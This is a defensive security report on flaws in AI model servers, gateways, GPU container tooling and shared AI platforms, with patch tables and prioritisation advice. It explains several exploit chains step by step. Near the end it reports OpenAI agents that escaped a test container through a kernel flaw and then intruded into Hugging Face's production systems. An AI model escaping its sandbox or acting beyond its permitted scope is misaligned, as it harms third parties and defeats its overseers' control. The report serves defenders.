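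In November 2025, Oligo reported finding the same pattern in several other AI projects, including SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Programmers had copied code from one project to another, and a comment in one SGLang file named vLLM as its source. When a flaw of this kind appears in one model server, operators of similar servers should therefore check theirs.

vLLM's developers declined to fix a related flaw in an older part of the program (CVE-2025-30165). That part had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and a repair would have required extensive changes. Anyone who turned it back on still had the flaw.

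The proper fix is to exchange messages in a data-only format and check who sent them. A private network between the machines limits the danger in the meantime.

### Database injection

A program looks something up in a database by sending it a query, usually written in SQL. If the program builds the query by pasting in text from a request, the sender can write text that the database will treat as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the sender's text separately, so the database handles the text only as data.

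LiteLLM made this mistake in the code that checks keys. The gateway pasted each key into a database query, so an attacker could send commands to the database in place of a key (CVE-2026-42208). The query ran before the login check was complete, so the attacker needed no account (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*). The database held the gateway's own keys, the keys for every model provider, and the gateway's startup settings. An attack on the insurer would have exposed nearly everything of value on its gateway without the attacker running any code.

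LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme and fixed it in version 1.83.7. Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off error logging in the gateway's settings. According to SC Media, this kept strangers' input from reaching the faulty query. Clark advises anyone who ran an affected gateway on the internet to replace every key stored in it, even without evidence of theft.

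### Faulty permission checks

Here the server checks who the user is but not whether that user may perform the action. An attacker needs a valid account or key, but often one with the fewest permissions is enough. The fix is to check the user's role before every action that changes settings or starts a program.

LiteLLM's best-known example is CVE-2026-42271. GCVE (2026), an open vulnerability database, reproduces its official record. Users can have the gateway test the connection to a new MCP server before saving it. The test accepted a complete configuration, including the command that starts a local server, so anyone with a valid key could use it to run commands on the gateway's machine.

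If the insurer had given each department a key with a small monthly budget, a thief who found one in an old script could have run commands with all the gateway's rights and read the provider keys, despite the budget limit.

CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 8 June 2026. Attackers were still trying to exploit it on 7 November, when decoy servers run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, recorded 167 connections. Connections to decoys show that attackers are interested, but not how often they succeed.

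The same test feature is part of CVE-2026-30623, the LiteLLM flaw that OX Security reported in April. Version 1.83.7 is the first stable release that fixes both flaws, so one update may be enough. But *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) lists another flaw in how LiteLLM handles these commands, CVE-2026-136535, which the security company VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited flaws on 26 November.

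Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-35029, let any logged-in user change the gateway's configuration. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), the user could then run code, read files or take over an administrator's account. Version 1.83.0 fixed the flaw by requiring the administrator role.

NVIDIA's model server, Triton, failed to check who owned an area of memory. In August 2025 Wiz described how an attacker without an account could take over the server in three steps:

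1. The attacker sends an oversized request. Triton's error message reveals the name of a private memory area that it shares with one of its own components.
2. The attacker uses a normal Triton feature, which lets users exchange data through shared memory, and gives the name of the private area. Triton doesn't check whether the area belongs to the user.
3. The attacker can now read and change Triton's internal data, and uses this to run code.

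NVIDIA scored the three flaws in this attack path between 5.9 and 8.1, so none is critical on its own. A team that patched only critical flaws would have left the whole path exploitable.

### File-path errors

Servers often build file paths from text in a request. If they don't check the resulting path, it can lead outside the intended folder, and an attacker may be able to read secrets or overwrite programs. The fix is to work out the final location before accessing the file and refuse anything outside the folder. Running the server under an account that can open only the files it needs limits the damage.

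Langflow had such an error in the feature that displays users' profile pictures (CVE-2026-33497). *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), from the security company CrowdSec, explains that a stranger could use it to read any file that Langflow could open. One of these files contains the secret Langflow uses to sign login tokens, and anyone with that secret can make valid tokens. The operator has to replace the secret after updating, because a copy stolen earlier would still work. CrowdSec saw attempts at this attack from 275 internet addresses between 19 and 31 August 2026.

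In Ollama, the error let attackers write files as well as read them (CVE-2024-37032). Ollama downloads a model as several files, each identified by a hash. It didn't check the hash's format, so a malicious registry could send a file path instead, and Ollama would save the file there. Wiz, which discovered the flaw, showed that an attacker could use it to take control of Ollama in a standard Docker container. Ollama had no login of its own, so an attacker who could reach a server could make it download from a malicious registry. Wiz found more than 1,000 exposed Ollama servers in June 2024.

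LiteLLM has had two file-reading flaws with very different severity scores. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) lists CVE-2026-145672, published on 6 December 2026, with a score of 10.0 and says it can be exploited without a login. Exploiting CVE-2026-59819 requires an administrator's account or similar rights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59819* (2026) scores it 2.1 under CVSS 4.0 and 4.9 under version 3. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59819* (2026) describes LiteLLM's fix as only an extra layer of defence, since the attacker must already have privileged access.

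The December flaw affects version 1.106.2, which some users pinned after the malicious October release. The first safe version in that series, 1.106.5, also fixed the enterprise flaw that LiteLLM kept secret for three weeks. The two flaws may be the same, in which case the flaw received its public number almost six weeks after the fix came out.

### Features that run user code

Some platforms run their users' code by design. This becomes a flaw when unauthorized people can use the feature, or when the code runs with all the server's permissions. The fix is to restrict the feature to trusted users and run their code in a separate container without credentials. Operators who don't need the feature should turn it off.

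Langflow lets users write components in Python. Before version 1.3.0, the function that checks a component ran code sent in the request without requiring a login (CVE-2025-3248, CVSS 9.8). CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 5 May 2025. Social-media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) show that attackers were still exploiting it in November 2026, in one case to look for keys to AI services.

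Attackers have since exploited several other vulnerabilities in Langflow. In August 2026, ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that CISA had added CVE-2026-9198 to its KEV catalog. That flaw let strangers run code by combining several of Langflow's functions. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through another flaw, CVE-2026-0768.

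IBM, which makes Langflow, disclosed four more flaws on 28 October. Two have a severity score of 9.8, and attackers can exploit them without an account (Cornelißen, 2026, *Langflow*). A third lets a user with limited permissions get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit a component containing operating-system commands. The flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offers no workaround, so operators need version 1.13.0 or later. Given its record of security flaws, Langflow belongs on an internal network even when it is up to date.

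LiteLLM lets administrators write guardrails, which are checks on requests and answers, in Python. Shriki found that this code could take full control of the machine or container running the gateway (CVE-2026-59821). The attack requires a login, but anyone can get into the roughly 295 gateways that have a default key or no login.

Shriki also found that an administrator can make the gateway forward requests to any address. In a cloud, this includes the internal address where a machine gets its cloud credentials. This behaviour has no CVE or fix because it isn't classed as a vulnerability. That classification is defensible, since administrators already have wide powers, but it leaves the operator to limit the risk. The insurer can block the gateway's access to the internal address and give the gateway's machine only the cloud rights it needs.

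### Fixed versions and evidence of attacks

| Flaw | Software | Fixed in | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 | Ray | Disputed; optional login since 2.52.0 | Campaigns reported in 2024 and 2025 |
| CVE-2024-37032 | Ollama before 0.1.34 | 0.1.34 | None reported at disclosure |
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, with Mooncake | 0.8.5 | None reported at disclosure |
| CVE-2025-23319, -23320 and -23334 | NVIDIA Triton before 25.07 | 25.07 | None known in August 2025 |
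| CVE-2025-3248 | Langflow before 1.3.0 | 1.3.0 | In KEV since May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Langflow before 1.7.1 | 1.7.1 | 275 addresses in August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 | Attempts in April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 | In KEV since June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-145672 | LiteLLM before 1.103.10, and some later versions | 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 or 1.106.5 | None known on 6 December 2026 |

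Each version in the table fixes only the flaw in its row. For example, a gateway on LiteLLM 1.83.7 is safe from the two flaws fixed in that version but still has the one published in December. An operator should use the table to find old installations, then move them to a current release.

### How quickly attacks follow

Clark's team at the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the database flaw in LiteLLM at 04:24 UTC on 26 April 2026, 36 hours and 7 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global advisory database. LiteLLM had published its own advisory on 20 April, so an attacker watching the project directly had more than five days. The 36 hours are a better measure of how long most defenders had, because many automated alerts depend on the global database.

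The attacker went straight to the three database tables that contain secrets, and when one table's name failed, they retried it with the correct capitalization. They had probably studied LiteLLM's source code or had help from an AI model.

Sysdig saw no use of stolen keys afterwards, and Clark describes the incident as an attempt rather than a confirmed compromise. One expert quoted by SC Media refers to attackers extracting secrets from the database, which Sysdig's evidence does not establish.

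Clark told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours. One fast attack doesn't establish a new average, and attackers took longer to exploit other flaws in AI platforms. CISA listed CVE-2026-42271 a month after the official record appeared. A public test for Langflow's profile-picture flaw, which attackers could adapt, was available on 13 July 2026. CrowdSec began watching for attacks on 3 August and saw the first on 19 August.

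An operator can't predict which flaws attackers will exploit quickly, so the same-day rule has to cover every flaw that strangers can reach. Old flaws also remain dangerous. Attackers were still using CVE-2025-3248 about 19 months after its disclosure, presumably because they kept finding unpatched servers.

### Deciding what to fix first

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that changed how US federal agencies set their deadlines for updates. Agencies now have to consider four questions, which a copy of CISA's *BOD 26-04* sets out:

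- Can someone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the system?

Each question has two answers, which makes 16 combinations. According to the security company Tenable, agencies have three days to fix vulnerabilities with the most dangerous combinations and must also check whether an intruder has got in. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out its own exposure. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but the insurer can use the same questions and CISA's answers.

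For an AI platform, the insurer should also ask which credentials an attacker could reach, because CISA's fourth question covers only control of the affected system. LiteLLM's database flaw might count as partial control, since it gave access to a database rather than the whole machine, but that database contained the keys for every provider.

A listing in CISA's KEV catalog is strong evidence that a flaw is being exploited, but the catalog misses some exploited flaws, so a flaw's absence is only weak evidence that it isn't being exploited. Langflow's profile-picture flaw was missing from the catalog in late August 2026, while exploit attempts were coming from 275 addresses. In November, VulnCheck listed two exploited LiteLLM flaws that CISA had not listed.

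Suppose that in early September 2026 the insurer has four flawed systems and one person to fix them:

- **The gateway** has LiteLLM's MCP login flaw, CVE-2026-59822. Claims staff who work from home reach it over the internet.
- **Kestra**, a workflow platform that produces nightly reports, has a flaw that lets anyone who can reach it run commands without logging in (CVE-2026-49869). It is on the office network. FireCompass reports that attackers are already using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners.
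- **Triton** runs the model that finds dents in photographs of cars. Repair garages send photographs directly to it over the internet. It has the three flaws that Wiz combined.
- **vLLM** runs the chatbot's open model on two GPU machines. It has the Mooncake flaw, but only the gateway and the two GPU machines can reach it.

| System | CVSS | Reachable from | Known attacks | Credentials within reach | Order by CVSS | Order by risk |
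|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 8.8 | The internet | Yes, in KEV | MCP tools, including the claims database | 3 | 1 |
| Kestra | 10.0 | The office network | Yes, in KEV | Password for the reporting database | 1, tied | 2 |
| Triton | 8.1 at most | The internet | None known | None | 4 | 3 |
| vLLM | 10.0 | Three internal machines | None known | None | 1, tied | 4 |

The insurer should update the gateway first, even though two other systems have higher scores, because outsiders can reach it, attackers are using the flaw, and the claims tool behind it has its own access to customer data. The insurer should update it the same day, or block outside access until it can.

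Kestra comes second because an attacker would first have to get into the office network, for example through an employee's infected laptop. It ranks ahead of Triton because criminals have a working method for attacking it, whereas Triton holds no credentials and nobody has reported attacks on it. Some teams might still put Triton ahead, since garages and strangers can already reach it. The choice would be closer if the insurer couldn't run code on either system without touching customer data.

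A team that went by CVSS alone might patch vLLM first and leave the gateway unpatched for another day or two. The vLLM update can wait for routine maintenance, provided someone confirms that the network rules keep other machines out. They should also check whether the server uses Mooncake. If it doesn't, attackers can't exploit the flaw, despite its score of 10.0.

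## Containing GPU workloads and preventing container escape

An attacker can run code inside a model server's container by exploiting a flaw in the server or through a malicious package that the insurer has installed there. Getting from the container to the host is called a container escape. An attacker who does this can read the files and credentials of every other container on the machine.

### How the host separates a container

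When the insurer starts its model server, Docker passes the settings to a program called containerd, which uses another program, runc, to create the container. runc relies on features of the Linux kernel:

- **Separate views of the system.** Namespaces give the container its own set of files, processes and network connections. The model server can't see another container's processes.
- **Resource limits.** Control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory and processor time the container can use.
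- **Reduced privileges.** Linux divides an administrator's powers into separate permissions called capabilities, and a container normally gets only a few. A filter called seccomp also blocks many system calls, which are requests to the kernel.

The container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let a program in the container take over the host even if all three protections are working.

### Why a GPU needs a privileged helper

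A container normally can't see the host's GPU. It also lacks some of the driver's libraries, which have to match the driver on the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds both. Wiz describes how this works with Docker:

1. During installation, the toolkit makes itself Docker's default program for starting containers.
2. When someone starts a container, the toolkit adds a hook to its definition and passes the definition to runc. A hook is a program that runs at a set point during startup.
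3. runc prepares the container's files and runs the hook.
4. The hook makes the GPU and its libraries appear inside the container, which is called mounting them.
5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the model server.

The hook in step 4 needs administrator rights on the host, and it works with files from the image before all the container's restrictions are in force. If a stranger made the image, a mistake in the hook can give that stranger control of the host before the model server starts.

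On a Kubernetes cluster, NVIDIA's GPU Operator usually installs the toolkit on each GPU machine. The Operator has its own version numbers, so advisories list both products.

### CVE-2024-0132 and its incomplete fix

Wiz found the first of the toolkit's major flaws, CVE-2024-0132, a time-of-check to time-of-use error that NVIDIA patched in September 2024. For compatibility, an image can include its own versions of some GPU libraries. The toolkit looked for these in the image, worked out where each path led inside the container, and then mounted them one at a time. An attacker could arrange the image's files so that the first mount changed where the next path led. The toolkit didn't check the path again, so it followed the changed path and mounted the host's entire file system inside the container.

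The container could read the host's files but not change them. It could still send messages to programs on the host through sockets, which look like files but accept messages even when the file system is read-only. Wiz used Docker's control socket to start a second container with full rights over the host.

CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2024-104* (2024) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0 and recommends version 1.16.2 of the toolkit and 24.6.2 of the GPU Operator, but these versions turned out to be insufficient.

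The next flaw, CVE-2025-23359, let attackers bypass the first fix. The official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), doesn't mention the earlier flaw, but Wiz reports that NVIDIA's own security team found the original patch incomplete and that the new CVE covers the bypass. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes the same problem, which the company found while reviewing the patch.

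The complete fix came in February 2025, so a team that had updated promptly in September remained exposed for more than four months. Trend Micro adds that version 1.17.4, which contains the fix, is still vulnerable if an operator enables the `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container` option, so checking the version alone is not enough.

### CVE-2025-23266 and Pwn2Own Berlin

The third flaw had a different cause. An image can set environment variables for the program it contains. One of the toolkit's hooks, which ran on the host with administrator rights, also received these variables. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that an attacker could use them to make the hook load a library from the image and run the library's code with the hook's rights. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw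 to a lack of restrictions on the variables before the hook starts.

Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz entered the flaw in Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers demonstrate attacks on widely used products. Wiz says it reported the flaw to NVIDIA there on 17 May 2025. Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, gives the date as 5 June, perhaps because it sent NVIDIA its formal report later.

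NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. According to the copy in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), the flaw has a CVSS score of 9.0 and affects the toolkit up to 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator up to 25.3.0. Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 fix it. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected too, but NVIDIA is the better authority on its own releases. Administrators who couldn't update could turn off the `enable-cuda-compat` hook. The same update fixed CVE-2025-23267, which let an image tamper with data or disrupt the host.

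Changing how containers access the GPU would not have been a dependable defence. CVE-2024-0132 did not affect machines that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way to give containers access to devices. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only machines that used CDI.

The Hacker News reported Wiz's estimate that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments. Neither the article nor Wiz's technical post explains how Wiz arrived at the figure. Wiz scans its customers' clouds for vulnerable software, so the figure probably comes from those clouds, which may not be typical. The figure is also a poor guide to how many clouds an attacker could have taken over, because one old GPU machine may be enough for a whole environment to count as affected, and the attacker would still have to get a malicious image onto that machine.

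MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that found no exploitation, but the assessment dates from 18 July 2025, a day after the record appeared.

### NVIDIA's bulletins of 2026

NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check error in the toolkit, CVE-2026-24260, on 1 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) scores it 8.5 and lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround but confirms that toolkit 1.19.1 fixes the error.

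| Flaw | Cause | CVSS | Fixed in toolkit | Fixed in GPU Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Image changes a path after the check | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incompletely | 24.6.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Bypass of the first fix | 8.3 | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Hook accepts variables from the image | 9.0 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another time-of-check error | 8.5 | 1.19.1 | A version after 26.3.1 |

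An up-to-date toolkit doesn't protect against flaws in the GPU driver. Part of the driver runs inside the host's kernel, and every container that uses the GPU sends requests to that part. On 30 September NVIDIA disclosed five high-severity driver flaws, most of which allow an attacker to run code and gain privileges.

On 6 December the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to break into its data centre in Gwangju. It recorded the first attempt on 29 November. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that the attackers reached a container, and that malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, which run virtual machines and keep them apart. NHN Cloud hasn't named the flaws. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether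 these included the five flaws from September. Operators therefore can't confirm that a particular driver version would have stopped the attack, but installing the newest one is still sensible.

NVIDIA's sandboxing software has had escape flaws as well. In August 2026 the company fixed 18 vulnerabilities in OpenShell and NemoClaw. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that one, CVE-2026-65093 (score 9.9), let code escape from an OpenShell sandbox.

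Researchers have also attacked the memory on graphics cards using Rowhammer, in which a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), an attack called GPUThor changed bits despite the card's error correction and gained administrator rights on the host. The demonstration used a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, so it doesn't show whether data-centre cards with other kinds of memory are vulnerable.

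### runc flaws of November 2025

runc has had similar problems on machines without a GPU. In November 2025 its maintainers disclosed three flaws, each of which allowed a full escape, according to their notice on the oss-sec mailing list.

Linux presents some kernel settings as files in a folder called /proc. runc hides the dangerous ones by placing a harmless file over them. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025), an attacker exploiting CVE-2025-31133 could swap the harmless file for a link to one of those settings, which runc then made writable instead of hiding. CVE-2025-52565 was a related error in how runc sets up the container's console. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces the third flaw, CVE-2025-52881, to an incomplete fix from 2019.

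In the runc flaws too, a privileged program trusted files that an attacker could change during startup. GPU containers use a second such program, the toolkit. An attacker could also exploit the runc flaws through an image's build instructions, so a company that built an untrusted image could have been exposed even if it never ran the image.

BeyondMachines lists 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 as the first fixed versions. It considers user namespaces the most effective mitigation, which let a program run as administrator inside the container but as an ordinary user on the host.

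### Kernel flaws exploited in 2026

Kernel flaws threaten every container on a host, with or without a GPU. The table covers four that were important in 2026.

| Flaw | Part of the kernel | Fixed in | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-0492 | Control groups, version 1 | Updates from 2022 | Exploited in 2026 |
| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | Cryptography | 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 | In KEV since May 2026 |
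| CVE-2026-53362 | IPv6 networking | 7.1.3; in older series, 6.18.38, 6.12.95, 6.6.144 and 6.1.177 | In KEV since August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Sockets for local communication | 7.1.10 and 7.2 | None confirmed by late September 2026 |

The Hacker News (2026) lists the fixed versions for Copy Fail, and UW–Madison lists those for CVE-2026-53362. These version numbers apply to the main Linux kernel. Distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the new version number, so an operator has to check the distribution's advisory.

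iThome's *容器逃逸* reports that the security company Kaspersky warned of a supply-chain campaign using the oldest flaw in the table, CVE-2022-0492, four years after its disclosure. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel*, the flaw is a danger only to unpatched kernels with the older version of control groups turned on.

AI agents have also exploited CVE-2026-53362. *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* (Smith, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on an internal hacking evaluation for which the company had reduced its safeguards. The agents found the published flaw, adapted an attack and escaped from a container running Artifactory, a server for storing software packages. They gained administrator rights on the host. OpenAI says customer data was not affected. The incident shows that the attack works on a real system, but it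 does not reveal who was behind the attacks that led CISA to list the flaw.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) offers a temporary workaround that turns user namespaces off. This also rules out the protection advised for runc, in which the operator places the whole container in a user namespace, and it breaks container tools that run without administrator rights. A seccomp filter is more targeted because it can stop programs inside the container from creating new namespaces, which the kernel flaw requires.

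CVE-2026-80521 is a Linux kernel flaw that lets an attacker escape a container and gain root access to the host. The kernel's developers released a fix on 6 August 2026, but Ubuntu had not delivered it for any of its three affected long-term releases when the security company DepthFirst published attack code 47 days later. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) explains that the attack uses only system calls that containers are normally allowed to make, so namespaces, cgroups and seccomp don't stop it. Neither DepthFirst nor Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, offered a workaround. Ubuntu users had to patch the kernel themselves or move untrusted programs to stronger isolation.

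DepthFirst concludes that AI has made escapes so much easier to find that organisations should no longer treat containers as a security boundary. The company has an interest in saying so, since its own AI model found the flaw. But a researcher at OpenAI had independently reported the same flaw, and attackers have exploited the other three flaws in the table. An ordinary container still limits malware that doesn't try to escape, such as a program that only collects the passwords it can read.

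### Comparing isolation methods

A user-space kernel is a program that runs between the container and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, handles most of the container's system calls itself. Firecracker and Kata Containers use small virtual machines, or microVMs, each with its own Linux kernel. A dedicated host runs programs for only one customer or application.

| Method | What an attacker has to break | GPU support | Main cost |
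|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, runc, the toolkit or the GPU driver | Through the toolkit | Very little |
| User-space kernel | gVisor and the limits around it, or a privileged helper outside it | gVisor supports the toolkit | Slower system calls and file access |
| Small virtual machine | Usually the machine's own kernel, then the hypervisor or the host's kernel | Kata can assign a whole GPU to one machine; Firecracker has traditionally had no GPU support | Memory for another kernel, and a GPU that others can't use |
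| Dedicated host | The network or the systems that manage the host | Full | Unused capacity |

Attackers could also exploit CVE-2024-0132 under gVisor, because the NVIDIA Container Toolkit mounted the host's files from outside the sandbox. Wiz found that taking full control of the host was harder there, since the step through Docker's socket needed changes on some Linux distributions. gVisor also has to pass GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver, so flaws in the driver remain a concern.

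If the operator assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine and installs the toolkit inside it, an attacker who exploits the toolkit reaches only that virtual machine. If the toolkit runs on the host instead, the virtual machine can't contain the attack.

Virtual machines still depend on the host's kernel for some tasks, such as sending network data. In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai showed that code inside a Firecracker virtual machine could exploit this dependence. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a test on the live service of Vercel, a cloud company, in which each network packet leaked about 32 bytes of the host's memory. On their own machines, the researchers also crashed the host and took control of it. Nobody has reported a real attack using this flaw (CVE-2026-99999, CVSS 9.3), and Vercel says no one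 in its security challenge read customers' data.

Shared folders are another weak point. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for isolating AI agents, exposed files or sockets outside the intended folder until version 0.42.0, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026).

Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, wherever several customers share a machine. In their conference talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) also recommend gVisor. The evidence supports adding a barrier, but these failures make it unwise to rely on any single one.

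Wiz gives no measurements of virtualisation overhead, and a figure from one program would be a poor guide to another. A model server does most of its work on the GPU, so gVisor would probably slow loading the weights more than generating answers. The insurer could replay the same 1,000 recorded questions under each method and compare startup time, memory use and answers per minute.

The cost of dedicated hosts is easier to estimate. Suppose the insurer's dent-detection model uses a GPU for 20% of the day and the chatbot's model uses it for 50%. One machine might serve both, while separate machines would double the hardware. The extra machine may still be worth buying, because repair garages send photographs to the dent model over the internet and the chatbot handles confidential questions.

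Some of the riskiest jobs don't need a GPU. For example, the insurer can open a stranger's pickle file and convert it to safetensors on an ordinary processor. A small virtual machine without credentials or internet access can replace the isolated container in that procedure at little cost.

### Checklist for flaws and settings

Software updates fix escape flaws, but they don't correct dangerous settings. The insurer should check the two separately.

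Patching for escape flaws should start with the hosts most likely to run images from unknown sources. Wiz points out that internet exposure is irrelevant to CVE-2025-23266, because the attack arrives inside the image. An internal test machine may therefore need the update before a public server does.

| Component | What to install | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1.19.1 or later | The option to use libraries from images is off |
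| GPU Operator | A version after 26.3.1 | Which toolkit version it has installed on each machine |
| GPU driver | The newest supported release | The host has actually loaded it |
| runc | At least 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3, depending on the series | Machines that build images have it too |
| Linux kernel | The distribution's fix for each CVE | Someone has restarted the host and confirmed the running version |

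The restart matters because installing a new kernel package leaves the old kernel running. PwnEscape showed that virtual machine hosts also need kernel updates.

With **dangerous settings**, an attacker may not need a flaw to leave the container:

| Setting | What it gives an attacker | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Nearly all of the administrator's powers, and the host's devices | Give the container only the GPU it needs |
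| Docker's control socket mounted inside | The ability to start a container with full rights | Remove it, and build images on a separate machine |
| Writable host folders | A way to change files that the host trusts | Mount only the necessary folder, read-only |
| The host's own process or network view | Access to other programs and to services meant only for the host | Keep the separate views |
| Extra capabilities, or no seccomp filter | More ways to attack the kernel | Use the default filter and remove unneeded capabilities |
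| An administrator account in the container | More power over the host after an escape | Use an ordinary account or a user namespace |

Docker's security team, quoted by Trend Micro, considers anyone with access to Docker's control interface to have administrator rights on the host. A container that can reach this interface through the Docker socket is therefore as dangerous as one in privileged mode, even if its other settings look strict.

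Kubernetes can refuse to start containers that use most of these settings. This would also have blocked the overprivileged containers that the March LiteLLM malware used to try to spread. The GPU Operator needs an exception because some of its own containers require privileged mode. The insurer should limit the exception to the operator's part of the cluster and let only the people who maintain the operator start containers there.

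## Running strangers' models and data on a shared platform

Some AI platforms process their customers' uploads on shared machines. A model hub runs customers' models so people can try them, and opens their datasets to show a preview. A training service runs customers' scripts. Each customer is a tenant, and an attacker can usually become one by opening an account.

Shared AI platforms run other people's code by design. A training script is code, a pickle model can contain code, and a dataset's configuration file can cause code to run if the program that reads it has a flaw. Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls used for a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests new code.

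The program that processes an upload, often called a worker, typically runs in a container on one node of a Kubernetes cluster. Four things keep it away from other tenants' data: the container's isolation, the node's cloud permissions, the container's Kubernetes permissions, and the internal network's rules. A flaw in the kernel or the NVIDIA Container Toolkit can break the container's isolation. But an intruder may not need such a flaw, because the worker often holds, or can request, credentials that work outside the container.

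### Tests of AI platforms since 2024

In 2024 Wiz tested Hugging Face's Inference API, which runs customers' models on request. The researchers copied a legitimate model, changed its pickle file so that loading it opened a reverse shell, and uploaded the altered copy as a private model. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* reports that Hugging Face's scanner flagged the copy as dangerous, but the platform still ran it. The scanner only gives warnings, because blocking every flagged file would stop many legitimate PyTorch models.

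Wiz's researchers used their container to get credentials from the metadata service, the internal address that supplies them to a cloud machine. Common configuration errors in the Kubernetes cluster then gave them access to other customers' models, datasets and Spaces, the small apps that Hugging Face hosts. Wiz also found a weakness in the container registry. An attacker could have used it to modify other people's models, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues*. Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues related to the test.

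In late May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to authentication secrets on its Spaces platform. BeyondMachines reports that the company revoked the affected tokens and began using a key management service for Spaces secrets.

Wiz tested two other platforms that year. The researchers uploaded a malicious model container to Replicate, a service that runs models for its customers. The container shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own programs, and Wiz could use it to interfere with a queue of other customers' requests. Replicate fixed the flaw, encrypted its internal traffic and restricted the network privileges of model containers.

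SAP AI Core is a service on which businesses train and run models. Researchers at Wiz started an ordinary training job, got around its network restrictions, and found internal services that required no login. One gave the researchers administrator rights over the cluster, which exposed customers' cloud credentials. They could also have altered images in SAP's container registry. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published them in July 2024.

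Later public tests, such as Unit 42's on Vertex AI and Azure and the PwnEscape test on Vercel, gained less access. They don't show that isolation has improved in general, because they cover only a few platforms and the researchers chose what to publish. The most serious known case also dates from July 2026, two years after Wiz's tests.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to enter part of the company's production systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own agents, which had left a test environment (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

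A detailed timeline followed on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face later clarified that the intruder was inside its systems for about two and a half of those days.
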